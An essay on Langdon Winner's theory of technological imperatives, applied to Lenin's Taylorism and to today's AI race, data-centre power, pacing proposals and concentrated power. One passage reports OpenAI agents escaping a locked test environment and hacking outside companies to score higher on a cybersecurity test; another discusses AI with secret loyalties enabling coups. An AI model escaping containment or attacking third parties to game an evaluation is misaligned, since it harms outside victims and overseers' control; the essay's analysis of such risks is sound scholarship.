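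British history gives the objection some support. Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* describes the debate over the Factory Bill of 1844, which concerned the labour of women and children. Factory owners treated child labour as a requirement of machines that had been designed for children. Their spokesman, Sir J. Graham, warned that shorter hours would be "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. Parliament limited hours anyway, and the predicted disaster didn't happen. Work became more intensive, children eventually went to school instead, and designers began to build machines for more skilled and disciplined workers. The owners' interest had been mistaken for a technical necessity. But the mills kept their managers and fixed hours after the reform, so the episode doesn't show that factory discipline itself was optional.

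Winner replies that whoever is in control "will be forced to take approximately the same steps" to maintain and extend the technology. He says that his theory can supplement class analysis. The two are compatible up to a point, since a ruling class might decide which systems a country builds, while anyone who inherits them has to keep them running. But they predict different outcomes when that class loses power, and Winner looks for the answer in Russia after 1917 (pp. 265-277).

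Winner divides the aims of twentieth-century socialism into two groups. Growth, employment, a supply of goods and a strong defence belong to what he calls the "technological maintenance state". The other aims come from Marx and Lenin, and include the end of classes, workers' control of industry and eventually the end of the division of labour. Lenin thought that pursuing the economic aims would bring the revolutionary ones closer. In 1918 he urged the Soviet republic to study and adapt the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who analysed workers' movements and prescribed the most efficient way to do each job. Lenin had scorned such methods as late as 1913, according to *The taylorization of Vladimir Ilich Lenin* (Scoville, 2001).

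Lenin's *State and Revolution*, written just before the October Revolution, rejects the authority of parliaments and capitalists but accepts that of technique. Lenin cites Engels, who had mocked the anarchists for supposing that anyone could run a factory, a railway or a ship without subordination. In the 1980 essay, Winner returns to Engels's argument. Engels imagines a cotton mill that the workers already own. The cotton still has to pass through many operations, timed by the steam engine, so the workers must keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinates them.

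Lenin believed that this discipline would be harmless because capitalism had made administration simple. Anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could check the accounts, so workers could take turns as managers. The engineers would obey the armed workers as they had obeyed the capitalists. Winner thinks this was the fatal mistake. As technical systems grow, they need more specialists, and the gap between mental and physical work widens. He firmly denies that a society can have modern productivity without hierarchy or a division of labour (p. 275).

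Winner says that by 1977 the Soviet Union had done remarkably well at the aims of the maintenance state and had "failed miserably" at the others. The praise now looks too generous, since Soviet growth was already slowing and the state collapsed in 1991, but few people would dispute the failure. Winner's explanation is that taking ownership of a network of machines and organisations does not enable anyone to change it, and a government fighting to survive will not experiment with it. He admits on page 273 that leaders' personalities, factional conflict, war and economic crisis also shaped the outcome, and says it would be "absurd" to credit technology alone.

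The order of events makes one of those other causes look especially strong. The libertarian socialist Maurice Brinton describes how the Bolsheviks, very shortly after taking power, placed the workers' factory committees under a national council in which unions under strong party influence were heavily represented. Almost immediately they folded that council into the Supreme Economic Council, which also had members nominated directly by the state. Party leaders thus subordinated the committees before anyone had time to learn whether the committees could run industry. Winner could answer that Lenin expected them to fail, but then the cause was a belief about technology, whether or not it was true. Scoville argues that Taylorism appealed to Lenin because its scientific claims matched those of "scientific socialism". This raises a similar difficulty for Winner, who says on page 277 that the movement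 he is tracing is not an ideological one.

The Russian case supports Winner's claim about specialists better than his claim about hierarchy, which he left open when he discussed the railways in 1980. A steelworks needs metallurgists whoever owns it, but that does not put them in charge. A fair test would compare plants with similar machinery and different forms of control. Winner mentions that Mao's China was trying to counteract such tendencies in its factories, but he finds the evidence inconclusive.

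Winner acknowledges that he has done little testing. On page 252 he suggests measuring how much of the federal budget, or of consumers' spending, fits his model and how much fits the ordinary one, but says this is not his purpose. On page 258 he says researchers could test the revised idea of technocracy, though precise indexes would be hard to devise. Because he allows on page 251 that people sometimes choose their ends first, no single case such as NASA or the B-1 can refute him. To test the theory, researchers would need to classify many decisions over several decades and see whether reverse adaptation was becoming more common, as it predicts.

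### Unplugging a system to learn what it does

Winner turns to remedies only in his last chapter, and reluctantly. He says most reformers think that technology needs legislation. They want experts to predict the risks, economists to count the costs, and politicians to share them out fairly. Winner thinks it more important to see that technology "in a true sense is legislation" (p. 323), because it sets lasting conditions for how people live. He compares a public that ignores this to an American constitutional convention whose members slept through the proceedings. The 1980 essay gives a clear example. Many disabled people had long been shut out of public life because they could not use buildings, buses and pavements that were designed, mostly through neglect, without them in mind. In the 1970s disabled people organised and began to get these things redesigned.

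Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, argues that such unintended effects matter even more politically than intended ones, because nobody has adequately imagined what they will mean for people's lives. He therefore wants public deliberation to begin as soon as design does. Winner's own list (pp. 326-327) is similar. The people a technology will affect should help plan it, non-experts should be able to understand it, and people should be able to change it later. Designs that make people more dependent should count as inferior. But Winner admits that the list sounds utopian, since existing technologies already occupy the space and use the resources, and he does not explain how to make, for example, a national electricity grid intelligible to its customers.

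His more original proposal is "epistemological Luddism", which means deliberately disconnecting a system to learn what it does. Bennett, in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, finds an early hint of it in a 1972 essay by Winner, which quotes a lyric by the musician Don Van Vliet about more being less. According to Winner, the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century, asked whether a machine improved the product and the work. He proposes that, without smashing anything, a group agree in advance to do without the car, the telephone or television for a time, record the habits and discomforts that appear, and then decide whether to restore the old arrangement. The members of a school or business could disconnect some of its links in the same way.

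The philosopher Alfred Nordmann reads this as a modest device for waking people who sleepwalk through a technological world. In a 2020 interview with Nordmann, Winner spoke of "tiny, modest steps" and said he had asked students to give up for a week one technology they depended on and write down what happened. A student can learn from this how much of her day depends on her phone, but she learns less about what a society without phones would be like, because her friends, bank and employer still have theirs. Nordmann regards the COVID-19 pandemic as an unplanned experiment on a larger scale. Offices closed and flights stopped for nearly everyone at once, so people could see which supposed requirements of work had been habits.

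The 1977 version was less modest. Winner wrote on page 333 that the best experiments would be to refuse to repair systems as they broke down, and his examples of what societies struggle to prop up include water supplies, power and sewers. Two pages earlier, he had ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety. Letting sewers fail would conflict with that limit, because although a city would learn a great deal about them, it would also have an epidemic.

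In his later lecture, Winner instead proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, with a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts whose members might be chosen at random. He blamed the office's closure on the Republicans' faith in markets and noted that similar bodies had survived in several European countries. Those countries had many of the same large systems as the United States, so his own account implies that it mattered a good deal who governed.

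## How well does the argument fit AI laboratories and the race between them?

Winner discusses artificial intelligence only briefly, in a chapter on how little people understand of the systems they depend on. On pages 287 and 288 he considers the hope that AI or systems theory will bring together the knowledge that specialisation has scattered. He finds such tools effective at certain tasks but of little help in giving people "a more intelligible picture of the whole".

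Today's chatbots weaken that verdict. A tenant can ask one how her boiler works or what a clause in her lease means, and usually get a clear answer. But she can seldom check the answer herself, and AI also adds to what people don't understand. Winner calls it concealed complexity (p. 285) when work that people once did step by step disappears into a machine. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

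The other passage (p. 304) concerns blame. The computer scientist A. L. Samuel had argued that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, replied that a programmer might set up an evolving program whose limits he did not understand. The programmer would then not fully know what it would do, and so would not have "full responsibility and credit" for it. Winner asks what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge". He thinks everyone in a complex system already has excuses. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, the lieutenant on trial pleaded that he was a cipher in a vast machine, while his superiors said they were too far away to know.

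In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. OpenAI treated the incident as its own problem. It could not have used Minsky's reasoning to excuse doing otherwise, because someone who runs a program she knows she cannot predict has still decided to run it. Courts have long held the keepers of wild animals liable for injuries they did not foresee.

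Few people who write about AI draw on Winner. One who does is the historian G. Pascal Zachary, who recommends a return to Winner's work in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He quotes Winner's roughly 25-year-old complaint that scholars of technology stress negotiation and choice while almost everyone else thinks people must "scramble to catch up". The political scientist Allan Dafoe also cites Winner. Most recent arguments about AI races and concentrated power resemble Winner's argument but don't build on it.

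### From models to power stations

The most capable AI models have many technological imperatives. Developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The chips run in data centres, which need cooling, substations, transmission lines and a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses.

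The chain of dependence also appears in law. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order also covers things those projects depend on, including transmission lines, gas turbines and semiconductors, and so comes close to a legal definition of what Winner called the means to the means.

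Some of these links are weaker than others, however. Chips need electricity, but it can come from gas, nuclear or solar plants. Trump's order changes the surroundings to suit the data centre, but legislators can also require data centres to adapt to the grid. Texas did so in June 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which makes large new users of electricity contribute to the cost of connecting them and allows the grid operator to cut their supply in an emergency.

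The amount of electricity isn't fixed either. The agency's projections for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, depending largely on how fast people adopt AI and how efficient it becomes. How much electricity AI "needs" therefore depends on how much AI people decide to build, and companies often justify building more by pointing to a rival. In its comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright limits on training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Models need text to learn from, but companies could pay for the copyrighted text they use.

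### When rivals supply the pressure

An engineer can check the claim "this model needs more electricity" without knowing whether anyone else is building a model. The claim "if we do not build it, they will" depends on what rivals want, what they can do and how much a lead is worth. Galbraith made this second claim about competing firms, and Winner's definition of an imperative does not cover it.

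Dafoe supplies a mechanism for it in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves around them. Some combinations bring more wealth or military power, and the societies that have them conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Eventually the survivors resemble one another in whatever gave the advantage, even if nobody wanted that result. Japan's rulers, for example, tightly restricted guns during two centuries of relative isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired a modern army, a steam navy and railways within a few decades.

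Dafoe thinks this kind of explanation works best at a large scale, so it leaves room for the constructivists' point that social groups shape particular designs. The explanation also requires that some competitors lose. A laboratory that falls behind can lose its customers, investors and staff within a few years. Among states, selection has usually taken decades or a war. Competition over AI has not yet eliminated any government, so governments that race today are acting on a forecast that those who fall behind will lose.

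Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. Each still gains by racing ahead if the other slows down, and loses by slowing down alone if the other races. Racing is therefore each laboratory's best choice whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a result they think is worse than the joint slowdown. A promise to slow down doesn't change this unless somebody can enforce it.

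But the laboratories may instead face what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if it were sure the other was doing so. Reliable inspection might then be enough to slow them both. The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the resulting AI would be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, undermine themselves. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war more likely, because each state has reason to stop the other from getting it, and also raises the risk that nobody will control the result. The paper concludes that a state that puts survival first should want to avoid the race.

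Some of the pressure comes from rules that governments could change. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American antitrust law may deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing safety information, because competitors who cooperate risk an investigation.

### The dispute over the race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that American officials misunderstand the race between the United States and China. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), he and Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They also report that Beijing was concentrating on spreading existing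 AI through the economy, and they found no sign of a state project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) concludes that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and, as of October 2026, still finds no clear evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It warns that China may feel compelled to try if the story takes hold.

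Zachary concludes from an earlier case, the atomic bomb, that a warning can set off a race for the thing it warns against. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and Germany's interest in uranium. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. The fear was still reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission only months before the letter.

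There is little evidence that race talk is now having this effect in China. Transformer reports that when the American plan appeared in 2025, opening with a line about a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting said it made arguing for safeguards much harder. That is one person's remark, in an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The claim that China has little interest in AGI is also open to dispute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that China's success in applying AI does not mean it has given up on AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing it.

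Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that American companies are racing one another. This matters for Winner's argument because a single government has authority over those companies and could slow them all at once without a treaty. Axios reports the usual objection, that Chinese developers would then take the lead. Their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already closing the gap. The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how large the American lead is and how long a slowdown would last.

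### What people could stop in 2026

On 2 June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the only constraints on them were financial and physical. Ten days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. In October the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treated the government's new role as licensing in practice.

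The withdrawal counts against Winner's claim that large technical systems govern the state, because officials overruled a leading laboratory. But it lasted less than three weeks and applied to finished models, which are easier to hold back than work on their successors.

On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow this research but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. They wrote that competition pressed every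 company and country not to slow down alone.

Winner tells a story on pages 299 and 300 that supports preparing such a brake early. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm ordered Germany's armies to mobilise for war on two fronts. Later that day he heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke answered that it could not be done, because the railway timetables had taken a year to prepare. The historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source, cites evidence that the Germans could have halted the plan. The Kaiser could not stop it because he did not know enough to overrule his general.

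The signatories also worried about speed. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had argued that a society nobody understands as a whole can still manage if it changes in small steps and each important interest has an agency looking after it. Winner asks on page 293 whether there is a rate of change at which this stops working. The signatories feared that automated research might reach such a rate. In their text, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they say that society may need "the option to buy time".

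In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the officials meant to restrain it.

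Winner would recognise the danger of regulatory capture, since he counted control of regulators among his patterns of reverse adaptation. A rich laboratory can afford risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can. But the waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, and he is asking for powers that officials could use against it, as they did in June. Whether the plan would lead to capture depends on details such as who pays the evaluators and who can overrule them. Either way, Amodei's proposal to delay the next model shows that the head of a leading laboratory does not regard the present pace as a technical requirement.

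### Who gets a say?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64 per cent of American adults held this view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. Many of the experts lean towards the majority view, but they have more ways to act on it than the public does. They can sign a letter that officials read, test a model before its release or work as evaluators inside a laboratory. This resembles the system Winner found in Price and Galbraith, in which people gain a say through what they know.

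Outside testers are still valuable, because a company has an interest in finding its own product safe. They might establish how often a model helps a novice break into a hospital's computers. But testing cannot settle how much of that risk is worth accepting for faster medical research. A poll does not settle it either, since people who say AI is moving too fast have not said what they would give up to slow it down.

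Elected politicians could make that judgement, but some have handed part of it back to the companies. In a statement of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a pace among themselves. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) asked more of the government, backing the employees' letter and calling for mandatory rules. Neither approach gives ordinary citizens the direct role Winner intended for them when he proposed citizens' councils.

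The letter also bears on Winner's doubts about ethics training for engineers. He asks on pages 304 and 305 what good it does to develop people's consciences and then employ them in organisations that make responsible conduct impossible. More than a thousand employees evidently had such consciences and thought their companies could not act alone. But Winner underestimated what employees could do together, since their letter won support from OpenAI and Anthropic within days.

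### Two accounts of concentrated power

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, is the recent work on AI closest to Winner's theory. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not operate without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to rely on it, and people lose the influence they had by being needed. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. For example, a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil states can neglect theirs.

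The large systems Winner described still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe what might happen if such systems no longer did. Their account is a forecast, and its weakest step concerns the law, because citizens who notice the change early could still vote to limit it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same process would weaken elections too, since AI would increasingly shape the culture and economy in which people vote.

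*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (April 2025), starts from the same fact but focuses on the risk that particular people could use AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes a state today needs many others to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. AI could remove that check. The paper discusses systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties hidden by their developers, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

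Winner's remark that it "matters little" who obeys an imperative does not fit this danger. Two presidents might build the same data centres, but only one might order the AI inside to ignore the courts. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend checks on people, such as rules against using AI to seize power, audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to advanced systems. Wider access could make gradual disempowerment worse, because more competitors mean more pressure to replace people. Merging the laboratories into one project would reduce that pressure but give its leaders the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

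The urgency of either danger depends partly on how quickly institutions can absorb AI. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving fast but think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. This almost reverses Winner's imperative, because if a technology works only after people have rearranged its surroundings, they can slow it by taking their time. A hospital that wants AI to prescribe drugs, for example, first has to settle who checks the prescriptions and who is liable for mistakes.

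Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to use this time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Their reasoning is more persuasive for hospitals than for AI laboratories, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July also had no time to adapt.
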